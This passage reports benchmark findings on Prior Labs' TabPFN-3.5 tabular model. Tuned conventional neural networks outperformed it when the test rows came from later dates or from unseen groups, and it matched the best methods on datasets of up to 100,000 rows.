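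Rescaling does not help when the relationship itself differs between the labeled rows and the rows to predict. On a second benchmark, Prior Labs found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks were still more accurate than TabPFN-3.5 when the test rows came from later dates or from groups absent from the labeled rows. Many of those datasets are very large, which may be part of the reason. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods.
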